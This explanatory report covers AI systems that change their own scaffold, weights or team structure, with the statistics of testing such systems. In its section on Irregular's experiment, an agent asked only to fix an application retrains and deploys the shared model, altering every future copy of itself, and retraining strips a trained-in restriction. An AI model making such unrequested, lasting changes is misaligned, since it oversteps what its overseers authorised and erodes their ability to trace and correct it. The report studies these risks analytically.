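Once someone gives the command, MOSS takes the batch through seven stages: locating the fault, planning a fix, reviewing the plan, writing the code, reviewing the code, evaluating the new version, and reaching a verdict. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, does the work within each stage, while a conventional program controls the order. Before the evaluation, MOSS builds the new version and runs it in containers, which are isolated environments that hold the software and everything it needs. The new version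 retries each failed task several times there, to expose unreliable behaviour.

The verdict can be that the batch is fixed, that more work is needed, that the underlying model is not capable enough, or that no patch to the present scaffold would help. To prevent endless attempts, MOSS also marks the process as converged at the best version so far if several iterations bring no improvement. A user who is told that an update has converged would therefore have to read the stored scores to find out whether the repair is complete or stopped improving partway.

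MOSS then waits for the user's consent before a supervising program outside the container restarts the assistant on the new code. The program checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row pass, the change is confirmed. Otherwise, the assistant returns to the last working version. The checks cover whether the container is running, whether it has recently sent a signal, and whether two status commands succeed. They would catch a crash, but not a version that runs smoothly and gives bad answers. The user's conversations, memory and credentials are stored separately and carry over unchanged.

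Cai and colleagues ran a trial with two office tasks, each in Chinese and English: checking whether support tickets had met their deadlines, and finding out why restocking jobs were failing. OpenClaw, running on the model DeepSeek V3.2, kept giving partial answers. MOSS traced these to how the scaffold handled results when the agent bundled several lookups into one command. It added 177 lines of code across three files and deleted one line. Part of the new code blocks the bundled command, and the rest adds a hint to the tool's output on how the model should proceed.

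| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ticket deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Each score is the average of three attempts, and only one task reached the passing score of 0.75. The two restocking tasks differ only in language, yet their scores after the change are far apart. Three attempts are too few to tell whether language or chance explains the gap.

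The trial tested the repair on the same four tasks that MOSS had been given to fix. It therefore shows that MOSS can find and fix a fault it has been given, but not how the fix affects the rest of the assistant's work. Consent was automatic in this run, so the trial provides no evidence on whether users would notice a bad change.

The trial also supports the argument for changing code less strongly than it might. The block on bundled commands works whatever the model does, but the hint is text that the model has to read and follow, and Cai and colleagues credit the hint with fixing the largest defect in the ticket tasks. A sentence in the assistant's standing instructions might have achieved some of the same gain, but the trial cannot show whether it would have, because it compares the new version only with the old one.

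### Model weights

None of the changes described so far alter the model itself. Retraining can alter its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the training task, and a person cannot interpret the new weights by reading them.

*SIA-W* (2026) describes a system that first improves its scaffold over several generations, changing the tools, the prompts and the code that runs them. Once the scaffold has matured, the system trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score on the task. The three test tasks are classifying the charges in legal cases, speeding up small programs for graphics chips, and removing noise from measurements of single cells. On LawBench, the legal task, the combined method scored 16 percentage points higher than improving the scaffold alone.

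The related paper *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that updates both the scaffold and the weights of a second agent, on the same kinds of task. The reported gains look much larger, at 56.6 percent on LawBench and 502 percent on the cell data, with a 91.9 percent cut in the graphics programs' running time. These figures measure progress from the initial agent, so they include the better scaffold's contribution. The 16 points are a closer guide to what retraining adds, though even they could partly reflect extra computation if the scaffold-only version had a smaller budget.

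Hebbar and colleagues suggest that scaffold updates shape how the model searches and acts, while weight updates give it an intuition for the field that no prompt could supply. If so, designers who want the best score will have a reason to let the weights change, even though those changes are harder to read than changes to the scaffold.

In most work of this kind, people still decide how the retraining happens. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model could use feedback from a task to decide how to update its own weights. To keep the problem small, they allowed only one round of improvement and one kind of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text.

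A model can also edit its weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the paper's automated newsroom, describes a study in which a model with 27 billion weights wrote code that changed some of them directly. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Of three smaller models, one made no edit and two broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. If the result holds, such edits leave an unusually good record of a weight change, because they are code that an engineer can read and reverse. Engineers could see from the code which weights changed, but they would still need tests to learn how the model's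 behaviour had changed.

### An agent that replaced its own model

The model is often chosen by one line in a settings file, so replacing it can be the easiest change to make to a system, as well as one of the most far-reaching. When a company runs a model on its own machines, a setting may point to a file of weights. An agent that can edit the setting or the file can change the model it runs on.

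In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular described an agent that changed what it could do after being asked to fix something else. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* begins with two copies of an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded the same saved weights. The model was from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

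The application turned requests in plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. For example, if a user asked for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09, the application should return the kelp command for it. At the start, it got none of the researchers' held-out test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle these queries. They did not mention training, weights or replacing a model. The agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, training tools and the weights, and it could put a new model into service.

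The agent identified the shared model as the source of the errors, retrained it, and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent. Irregular calls this agentic self-modification, which it defines as an agent changing the deployed model without explicit instructions to train, update weights or deploy a new model.

Whether agents proposed retraining depended heavily on their environment. They were more likely to propose it when training tools and the weights were available, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix of its own. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

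The researchers also planted six made-up values in the training data: an API key (a password for software), an email address, a home address and three other unique strings. TechRadar reports that the retrained model could reproduce the first three without access to the original data. In another test, retraining removed a restriction that the researchers had trained into the model.

This was a staged test, and Irregular had supplied everything the agent needed. Kelp was an invented language, so the agent was right that the model did not already know it. Retraining was a reasonable repair, and the simplest reading is that the agent set out to fix the application and changed itself as a side effect. The experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to a new model when the agent has the access needed to train one. It does not show how often this happens in real companies, many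 of which rent a model over the internet and give their agents no way to alter its weights.

Reloading the old weights would undo the change if someone had kept a copy and noticed the replacement. Noticing it may be harder than keeping a copy. Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be a legitimate engineering step but together produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. If the bug-report team's fixer retrained its model to write better patches, it would also change the tester, which runs on the same model and decides whether to accept those patches.

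## How a running system is switched to a new configuration

Switching between two configurations can cause a failure even when each works well on its own. Stopping the system first avoids most of the danger, and MOSS does roughly this when it restarts an assistant on new code. But a restart interrupts whatever the system was doing, and a change within a run has to happen while the task that needs it is still in progress.

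Suppose the orchestrator in the bug-report team splits the fixer into two specialists too early, while the tester is still checking the second patch. The repair fails, even though every agent is working as designed. The tester sends its verdict to the fixer, which no longer exists. The specialists open the program and find a half-finished patch that neither of them wrote. They have the fixer's notes, but these refer to "the other fix", which only the fixer understood, because it had written both.

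Conventional software has the same problem. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) gives the example of a program that books a hotel, then a car, then a flight, and cancels the earlier bookings if a later one fails. An engineer updates the hotel component after it has made its booking, and the new version uses a different format for booking numbers. If no car is available, the program calls the new version to cancel a booking that the old version made. The new version may find no such booking or the wrong one. The hotel component was idle when it was updated, so checking that a component is idle isn't enough.

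### Waiting until nothing depends on a component

The classic solution is quiescence, which Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, introduced as part of a general set of rules for changing a system's structure. They wanted the rules to apply without any knowledge of what the components were computing. In their scheme, a component is passive if it still answers requests but starts no work of its own. It is quiescent if it is passive and no transaction that needs it is in progress or about to begin, where a transaction is a series of steps and messages that completes one job. The rules allow an engineer, or a program, to

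- create a component at any time
- add or remove a link while the connected component is quiescent
- delete a component once it is quiescent and has no links left.

To split the fixer under these rules, the orchestrator first makes the reader passive, so that no new bug reports reach the fixer. It waits for the fixer and the tester to finish their open work, then removes the links, deletes the fixer, creates and connects the two specialists, and lets the reader resume. Because the tester has sent all its verdicts before the fixer is deleted, none of them goes to a missing agent.

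It is hard to decide what counts as one job. If the job is the whole bug report, the fixer becomes quiescent only when the report is closed, but the reason for splitting the fixer was that it could not close the report. It is more workable to treat each attempt at a patch as a job, from the first edit to the tester's verdict. The orchestrator can then safely make the switch after the tester rejects the second patch and before the fixer starts a third. This assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, which is doubtful, since a good third attempt would use what the fixer learned from the first two.

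Quiescence can also be slow to reach. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues' *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* describes a web portal that gets a security token from an authentication component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the authentication component to verify it. Quiescence protects the token, but it holds up both the portal and the processing component until the update is over. For programs that run many threads at once, Hayden, Saur and colleagues' *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs* cites warnings that waiting for every thread to reach a safe point could delay an update indefinitely.

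*Tranquility* (Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues, 2007) therefore proposed a weaker condition, which allows a program to replace an idle component in the middle of a transaction as long as the transaction has either finished with the component or not yet used it. The condition assumes that when one component calls a second, and the second calls a third, the last call does not depend on the original job. The token breaks this assumption. Once the authentication component has issued the token, it has finished with the portal, and the processing component has not yet contacted it. The weaker condition allows the authentication component to be replaced at this point, but if the new version uses different encryption, the token will fail.

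Baresi and colleagues propose a condition called version consistency, which requires that a transaction and everything it sets off, directly or indirectly, never use both the old and the new version of a component. A system can meet this condition by running the two versions side by side and letting the old one finish the jobs it began. The original fixer would then keep the invoice report and only later reports would go to the specialists, so the switch wouldn't help with the invoices. The condition also assumes that the links between components stay the same, so it covers replacing the fixer with a better one but not with two agents and four links.

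Some services avoid these conditions by letting an update break a few jobs and then rerunning those jobs. Sokolowski and colleagues accept this where retrying is easy, as on a social network. It suits agents less well because their runs are expensive and a repeated run may send the same message twice.

Sokolowski and colleagues reduce the waiting by identifying updates that do not change what a component does, such as a renamed variable or a new comment. These can be installed whenever the component is idle, even if a job is only half finished. They made up at least 60 percent of updates in eight large code collections. In simulations of 106 business workflows, the method cut update delays by 47.8 percent on average compared with the best earlier approach. Harmless edits to an agent's instructions would be hard to identify in the same way, because a model may respond differently when the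 instructions are only reworded.

### Carrying the state across

Research on dynamic software updating, which means changing a program without stopping it, treats a running program as a pair (s, P). P is the code and s is the state, meaning everything the program currently holds in memory. An update turns the pair into

(T(s), P′)

where P′ is the new code and T, the state transformer, is a function that converts the old state into a form the new code can use. In the hotel example, T would rewrite each stored booking number in the new format. By the usual definition, the update is valid if the program, continuing from (T(s), P′), arrives at a state that the new code could also have reached from its own starting point. After that, the program behaves as though it had been running the new code all along.

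Baresi and colleagues consider an update correct if transactions that end before it meet the old specification, those that begin after it meet the new one, and those that span it meet one or the other. They prove that no algorithm can check this for every possible update, even if both versions are correct and the component is idle.

The proof that no algorithm can check every update uses a program that computes g(g(2)) and must return 0. The old g returns 0 for any input. The new g returns 1 when given 2, returns 0 when given 1, and for any other input first runs some arbitrary program h and then returns 0. Each version is correct by itself, since the old one gives g(0) = 0 and the new one gives g(1) = 0. But if the update arrives between the two calls, the new g receives 0 instead of 1 and runs h, which may never finish. An algorithm that could check this update for every h could also tell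 whether any program eventually halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Conditions such as quiescence avoid the problem by restricting when an update may happen, but they also rule out some harmless updates.

In the bug-report team, the state includes the fixer's notes, the two rejected patches, the current files and the orchestrator's count of failures. The transformer must turn this into starting states for two agents. If it sorts the notes by file, the web specialist gets the notes on the export page and the database specialist gets those on the database code, but neither set shows that a repair to one had broken the other. If it copies the failure count unchanged, the specialists start with two failures on record and no patches of their own. A newly formed team could not have reached that state, which would immediately trigger another split.

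The usual definition of validity works for counters and booking numbers, but much less well for notes that a language model wrote. A model can in principle produce almost any sentence, so almost any notes, however misleading, count as valid because the new team could have written them. Bad notes are also unlikely to crash the new agents, which will read them and continue working. Engineers can check parts of the state with a definite format, such as counts, file versions and permissions, but to check the notes they need to test how the new agents behave after reading them.

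A system can switch configurations without transferring any state. *Autonomous Reconfiguration Procedures for EJB-based Enterprise Applications* (2018), which covers business software written in Java, requires quiescence when a new module takes over sessions or a database from an old one, but not when nothing passes between them. The orchestrator in the invoice case took a similar approach when it sent the specialists the reader's description but none of the fixer's notes. If they had also received a clean copy of the program, they could have started at any moment, but they would have lacked the information revealed by the two failed attempts.

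### Splitting an overloaded agent while it is in service

In July 2026, Sidik, Levi and Kimhi of Toga Networks, a Huawei company in Israel, published a complete procedure for making such a change to a team of language-model agents. Their paper, *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, describes a system, ATM, that monitors a working agent for signs of overload and replaces it with a coordinator and two specialists. ATM changes a deployed agent for all its later tasks, whereas DyTopo and MANTA fit a team to a single query.

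ATM detects overload with a score called the Bottleneck Index, a weighted sum of six signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Queue depth | Calls waiting for the agent | 0.20 |
| Context thrash | How often the agent must reorganise its context between turns | 0.15 |
| Tool errors | Share of recent tool calls that failed | 0.20 |
| Role entropy | How evenly the agent's recent actions spread over different kinds of work | 0.20 |
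| Retry loops | Share of calls that repeat the same tool straight after an error | 0.15 |
| Waiting | Average time blocked on other agents | 0.10 |

Role entropy is Shannon's measure, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of recent actions in category k. It is 0 for an agent that only edits files and 2 for one that divides its actions equally among reading, editing, running code and querying a database. Sidik and colleagues give this signal as much weight as errors because, in their view, only role entropy rises before errors accumulate. They do not explain how they put call counts, durations and entropy on a common scale, so the weights alone do not show how much each signal matters.

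The trigger compares the index with a fixed threshold for each agent, which ATM sets at the 95th percentile of that agent's first 20 readings. A split begins when three readings in a row exceed the threshold. An agent that is already overloaded during those first 20 readings therefore gets a high threshold, and ATM may then treat the overload as normal.

An earlier version recalculated the threshold from all readings so far. Under sustained overload, each high reading raised the threshold that the next one had to exceed, so the trigger never fired, however heavy the load became. Sidik and colleagues found the fault only when they ran the whole procedure. It would have been easy to miss in normal use, because the system would have appeared not to need reconfiguring. With the threshold frozen, the trigger fired at reading 41, after overload began at reading 38, and the new team took over at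 reading 47.

Three invariants apply to every split:

- Capability monotonicity: no child agent has a tool that its parent lacked, or a higher level of trust.
- State-routing completeness: every item in the parent's memory reaches a child or appears in a log as dropped, with a reason, and no item reaches more children than its privacy level allows.
- Shadow-before-live: no new team replaces the old one until both have handled the same five tasks and the new team has done at least as well.

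Once the trigger fires, ATM prompts a language model to divide the parent's tools between two children. Ordinary code rejects the proposal if it gives a child a tool the parent did not have or gives both children the same tool. This limits which tools each child has, but not what it can do with them. The published check does not require every tool to go to one of the children, so a split that left one out would pass.

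Next, ATM divides the memory. Each item has a privacy level from 0 to 4, and a classifier judges which child needs it. If both need an item at level 2 or below, both get a copy. An item at level 3 or 4, such as a password or bank details, can go to only one child. The published pseudocode departs from this rule by dropping any sensitive item that both children need. A database password needed by both would be lost, and the log might record that neither child needed it.

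### What five tasks can show

ATM then tests the new team in a shadow run. For the next five tasks, the old agent keeps answering users while the new team works on the same requests without users seeing its answers. A language model judges whether each answer succeeds. ATM adopts the new team if the team succeeds at least as often as the old agent and either works faster or exposes less sensitive data. Otherwise, ATM discards the team and waits five minutes before it can try again. Each further rejection doubles the wait, up to an hour. ATM doesn't require a trial when it repairs a single failed tool call, because a bad repair affects only a task that was already failing, while a bad split could harm every later task.

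Five tasks are too few to protect a good incumbent. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and the candidate on 70 percent, with each result independent of the others. The incumbent gets all five right with probability 0.590, four with probability 0.328, three with probability 0.073, and fewer with probability 0.009. The candidate's chances of at least matching those scores are 0.168, 0.528, 0.837 and about 0.97. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives

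0.099 + 0.173 + 0.061 + 0.008 ≈ 0.34

A clearly worse team therefore passes the test of success about one time in three. The two teams' results may not be independent, because both work on the same tasks, but this hardly changes that probability. If the candidate fails every task that the incumbent fails, plus another 20 percent of all tasks, it matches the incumbent only when none of the extra failures occurs in the five tasks, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

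The candidate must still be faster or expose less data, but a team that gives up early on hard tasks may well be faster. A longer trial gives better protection. With 20 independent tasks, the worse team would match the incumbent about 7.5 percent of the time. A five-task trial can also lead to a better team being rejected. If the incumbent succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and the candidate on 90 percent, the candidate scores lower about one time in ten. These odds are for a single proposal, and repeated proposals give a bad team more chances to pass.

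Users do not see the candidate's answers during the shadow run, but the published procedure has no step that prevents the candidate from taking real actions with its tools. This is harmless for an agent that only reads. If the bug-report team's specialists were tested this way with their normal tools, they would edit the same program as the fixer at the same time.

### The swap

If the candidate passes, ATM creates a coordinator with the parent's identifier and network address, redirects the parent's incoming messages to it, and places the two children under it. ATM then switches the parent's entry in the system's register of agents to the coordinator in a single step, and terminates the parent. Other agents keep sending messages to the same address, so none of their messages go to the terminated parent.

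The swap handles work in progress less well. Kramer and Magee would require the parent to finish its current work before being deleted, but the published procedure has no step that waits for this. The omission matters because the trigger is designed to detect busy agents, with a long queue as one of its six signals. The underlying software may let a running task finish, but the paper does not mention this.

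The children's memory also has a gap, because ATM divides the parent's memory before the shadow run and the parent keeps serving users until the swap. The children handle the same five tasks, but they remember their own answers, not the ones users received. A user who then writes "do the same for the second file" may be referring to something the children never did. The procedure also has no way to reverse a swap. Sidik and colleagues use "rollback" to mean discarding a candidate that has not yet taken over.

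### The 720 runs

Sidik and colleagues tested four arrangements on three kinds of task, running each combination 60 times with the model DeepSeek-V3. In the research tasks, agents combined information from several sources. In the code tasks, they found and fixed a bug in a short program, and in the security tasks, they summarised a session that contained passwords and similar secrets.

| Arrangement | Research | Code | Security |
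|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90.0% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Two agents, tools divided at random | 98.3% | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Two agents, tools divided by ATM | 98.3% | 61.7% | 100% |
| The same, with memory divided as well | 98.3% | 48.3% | 95.0% |

In the main result, dividing the tools with ATM raised the success rate on code tasks from 3.3 to 61.7 percent, but dividing them at random raised it to 53.3 percent. The difference is five successes in 60 runs. By the chi-square test that Sidik and colleagues use for their other comparisons, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly half the time (p ≈ 0.46). The complete system, which also divides the memory, solved 29 code tasks, three fewer than the random division of tools.

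Even the gain from 3.3 to 53.3 percent may not come entirely from having two agents, because every two-agent arrangement also used a filter that removes secrets from prompts, and the single agent did not. Sidik and colleagues read through the single agent's failures and found that it tried to diagnose and patch at the same time, kept calling the same failing tool, and filled its context with error messages. Splitting the work between two agents could plausibly help with these problems. Testing a single agent with the filter would show how much of the gain came from the split.

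On security tasks, exposed secrets fell from two per task to none in all three two-agent arrangements, so the filter accounts for the fall. On code tasks, exposure stayed at one item per task after either kind of split and fell to zero only when ATM also divided the memory.

Sidik and colleagues wrote artificial tasks designed to make a single agent visibly fail, and the tools for searching and running code returned prepared outputs. They acknowledge this and say that tests on standard benchmarks are still to come.

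The 720 runs compare one agent with two, which is useful to know before building a system that splits agents. They do not measure run-time reconfiguration, because the test program fixed each team before its task began. No trigger fired, no agent handed over its memory mid-task, and no swap took place, so the runs do not show whether such a system can make the change safely.

A further experiment used the index to trigger splits, but with a simulator in place of the language model. The simulator makes an agent less likely to succeed as its role entropy rises. Since a split lowers role entropy, the simulated agents were bound to improve somewhat, and their success rate on code tasks rose from 45.3 to 68.2 percent. The trigger fired in 45 percent of research runs, 55 percent of security runs and 25 percent of code runs. Sidik and colleagues take these rates as a sign that the trigger does not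 fire too readily, but it fired least often on code tasks, where a split helped most.

The trigger was also tested on 100 invented records of overload. The full index detected 97 percent of them within eight readings. Without role entropy, it detected 78 percent. In most of these records only one signal rose, so the index was bound to miss any such record when its signal was left out. The published results include missed overloads but not false alarms. In a live system, false alarms would start needless trials, each doubling the number of model calls for five tasks.

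In one small experiment with real tools, DeepSeek-V3 read five short Python files, each with a single bug, ran the tests and wrote a fix. The single agent and the split team each succeeded in all 15 of their trials, but the single agent took 1.4 seconds on average and the split team 2.7. Under ATM's rule, a slower split team with equal success could replace the single agent only if it exposed less sensitive data.

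## Why tests before release cover less

Suppose the company tests its bug-report team on 300 old reports before release, and every repair succeeds. This is good evidence about future repairs if the new reports are of similar kinds and the team handles them in the same configurations, in roughly the same proportions. A team with a fixed configuration always meets the second condition, but a team that reorganises itself may stop meeting it even though nobody has changed the software since the test.

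### Counting configurations and histories

Four agents allow 4,096 patterns of directed links. A fifth agent raises the number of possible links to 5 × 4 = 20 and the number of patterns to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, before counting differences in roles, tools, instructions or memory.

Even if engineers allow only ten configurations, a system's behavior may also depend on the order in which it passes through them. A run that starts in any of the ten and changes twice, each time to a configuration other than the current one, has 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 possible histories. If the bug-report team splits its fixer into two specialists and later returns to a single fixer, that fixer inherits files the specialists edited and may act differently from one that has worked alone throughout.

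Munoz and Baudry (2009) faced both problems in *Artificial table testing dynamically adaptive systems*, with a web server that adds a cache and extra data servers as traffic grows. They described the traffic by the number of requests per second, the number of files available, and how widely the requests spread over those files. These properties give at least a million conditions and 10¹² ordered pairs of conditions. The pairs matter because the rules that choose the server's configuration can depend on earlier conditions, so the same traffic in a different order can lead to a different configuration.

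### What 300 successes show

The rule of three in statistics turns a run of successes into an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 300 successes, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

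That limit applies to the mixture of configurations in the trial. If the 300 runs were split equally among ten configurations, each would have only 30 successes, and the limit on its failure rate would be 3/30, or about 10 percent. To have 95 percent confidence in all ten limits at once, the company would have to accept a limit of about 16 percent for each. These higher limits are consistent with the overall limit of 1 percent, because if one configuration failed in 9 percent of its runs and the other nine never failed, the average would be 0.9 percent. Limiting each of the ten to 1 percent would take 3,000 successful runs, and doing the same for every pattern of five agents would take about 315 million.

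A rare configuration is even easier to miss. Suppose configuration A, the team as released, fails in 0.1 percent of its runs, and configuration B, the team with a split fixer, fails in 30 percent. If the orchestrator chooses B in 1 percent of runs, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%

A trial of 100 runs misses B altogether with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. B can also turn up in the trial and happen to succeed, so the probability that all 100 runs succeed is higher, at 0.67. Then the company redesigns its billing pages, and more reports involve both a web page and the database. The orchestrator now chooses B in 20 percent of runs, and the failure rate becomes

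0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 30% ≈ 6%

The rate has risen fifteenfold, although neither A nor B has got worse. Real workloads can shift the proportions further. For example, MANTA's audit rarely called for a reorganisation on planning tasks but almost always did on web research.

### How far a score carries over to another configuration

The example assumes that two configurations built on the same model can differ greatly in reliability. Benchmarks provide some evidence on this, because researchers often run one model in several scaffolds. But people built those scaffolds, and each run used only one, so the results cover differences between configurations but not the effects of switching between them.

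Some of the reported gaps are large. *Position* (2026) finds that the success rate of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 varies by 20 percentage points or more between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" for scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4 percent with another.

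*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. Part of such a gap can be noise, since rerunning another model with nothing changed moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks.

The benchmark can also be flawed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. On the earlier version, one model copied published solutions from the internet for 351 of the tasks it solved. A scaffold that gave a model web access could therefore have raised the model's score without helping it to program.

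Dan and colleagues ran three models, each in three scaffolds, on the 642 remaining tasks with internet access blocked. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded. It had more effect on token use, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a substantial effect on running time.

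These results are strong evidence that changing the scaffold doesn't always change the score much. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95 percent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap. Similar totals can also hide differences on particular tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in the first scaffold that it failed in the second, and 21 in the second that it failed in the first, so the totals differ by only six tasks even though the result changed on 36. Some of those 36 results would probably have changed in a rerun with the same scaffold too, because agents vary from run to run.

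Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tried to separate these effects statistically, using 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models if the ranking is supposed to hold in other scaffolds too. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1:

R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/nᵢ + σ²_MA/nₐ + σ²_e/(nᵢnₐ))

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks and nₐ is the number of scaffolds. σ²_M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²_IM comes from models that suit particular tasks, σ²_MA from models that suit particular scaffolds, and σ²_e from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but does not change σ²_MA/nₐ.

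Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold. For rankings of the models alone, they estimate 0.148 to 0.841, and even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the extra tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. But the structure of the formula also applies to the bug-report team, since more tests in configurations that have already occurred cannot average out the effects peculiar to those configurations.

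Hardy and colleagues also find an 84 percent probability that the scaffold has more effect than the model on which tasks succeed. So an overall score may carry over to a new configuration better than the result of any single test. This matters if one of the tests checks that the team never deletes a customer's invoices.

### Choosing which configurations to test

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a research roadmap, identifies only one study that directly applies language models to testing self-adaptive software. Most available testing methods come from work on conventional software with many settings.

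Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) tested every configuration of a real product, which makes their paper, *Test them all, is it worth it?*, an unusually good check on those methods. The product, JHipster, generates web applications, and its options allowed 26,256 configurations. Preparation took eight person-months, and the tests then ran on 80 machines for four nights. They found that 35.7 percent of the configurations failed to compile or build. Six combinations of options explained 99.1 percent of the failures, and no option caused a fault by itself. For instance, combining the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool broke 3,519 configurations because one template lacked a line for that pair.

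With the full results, Halin and colleagues could count how many of the six faults a smaller sample would have found.

| Configurations tested | Number | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own selection | 12 | 0 |
| Every option at least once | 8 | 2 |
| Every pair of options | 41 | 5 |
| A random sample | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Every set of three options | 126 | 6 |
| A random sample | 126 | 5.3 on average |

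Pairwise testing covers every pair of values from different settings, and a set of tests that does so is called a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four settings, two with three values and two with two. Nine tests cover every allowed pair of values, while testing every combination would take up to 36.

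The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Eight patterns are enough to cover every pair among the 20 links of a five-agent team. In the first pattern, all links are off. Each link is on in a different set of four of the other seven patterns. There are 35 such sets, enough for 20 links. Any two sets share at least one pattern, and each includes a pattern that the other lacks. Every pair of links therefore occurs with both on, with each on while the other is off, and, in the first pattern, with both off.

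Random sampling did nearly as well on JHipster because most of the faults were common. Pairwise testing is more useful for rare combinations. Only 128 configurations combined the MongoDB database with login through social networks, and all of them failed. A random sample of 41 configurations would miss that combination about 82 percent of the time, whereas a pairwise sample must include it.

Pairwise testing doesn't guarantee finding faults that need three or more settings. The one fault it missed in JHipster involved four options, and the three-option sample caught it partly by luck. Testing each combination once is also not enough for agents. A faulty JHipster combination failed every time, but a pattern of agents that fails in 30 percent of runs passes a single test 70 percent of the time. Running each of the eight patterns 300 times without a failure would suggest that each one's failure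 rate is at most about 1 percent. That would take 2,400 runs and leave over a million patterns untested.

Engineers can also force a configuration that rarely occurs by itself. If they make the orchestrator choose B, ten runs reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Without forcing, it would take about 1,000 runs for B to occur ten times. But the orchestrator normally splits the fixer only after two patches have failed, when the report is hard and the files are half-repaired, so forcing the split on ordinary reports tests an easier case. Replaying the files and messages from real failed attempts would be closer to actual use. Even then, forced runs measure how often B fails, not how often the orchestrator will choose it.

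A simpler remedy is to restrict the system to configurations that have passed. If the orchestrator may use only four patterns, 1,200 successful runs, 300 for each pattern, are good evidence that each one's failure rate is below about 1 percent. But the team then cannot form a fifth pattern when a task needs one. The restriction also covers only how the agents are linked. The database fixer's saved script would change the team's abilities in all four patterns without adding or removing a link.

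### Testing the changes themselves

Tests can cover every configuration of a system and still miss a fault in how it moves between them. Munoz and Baudry argue that pairwise testing of conditions is not enough for adaptive software, because the transitions also need testing. A system with ten configurations has 90 possible direct transitions, and 30 successful runs of each would total 2,700.

Munoz and Baudry took their method from civil engineering, where engineers simulate an earthquake by putting a model building on a shaking table. Their program generated sequences of 60 traffic conditions with sudden jumps, and searched for sequences that together also covered the pairs of condition values. To test whether these sequences could find mistakes, they made 90 faulty versions of the software that chooses the web server's configuration. They ran each version on 300 sequences and compared its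 choices with those of the original.

The sequences exposed 96 percent of the faulty versions, and the rest behaved exactly like the original. Some faults affected the removal of data servers and appeared only when traffic rose from low to high and then fell again, so a test that only switched from low to high traffic would have missed them. Other faults appeared only when traffic changed gradually, and tests using only sudden jumps would not have exposed them.

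The result is strong, but it comes from a single web server and faults that the researchers chose. They also had a correct version to compare against, which the company does not have for its bug-report team. Two different ways of dividing the work might both be reasonable, so a tester would have to judge the finished repair instead of checking the orchestrator's choice against a reference. Munoz and Baudry also ran 27,300 simulations in 55 minutes on 90 computers. Running that many tests on a team of agents would be harder, because the team might need several minutes and many model calls for one report.

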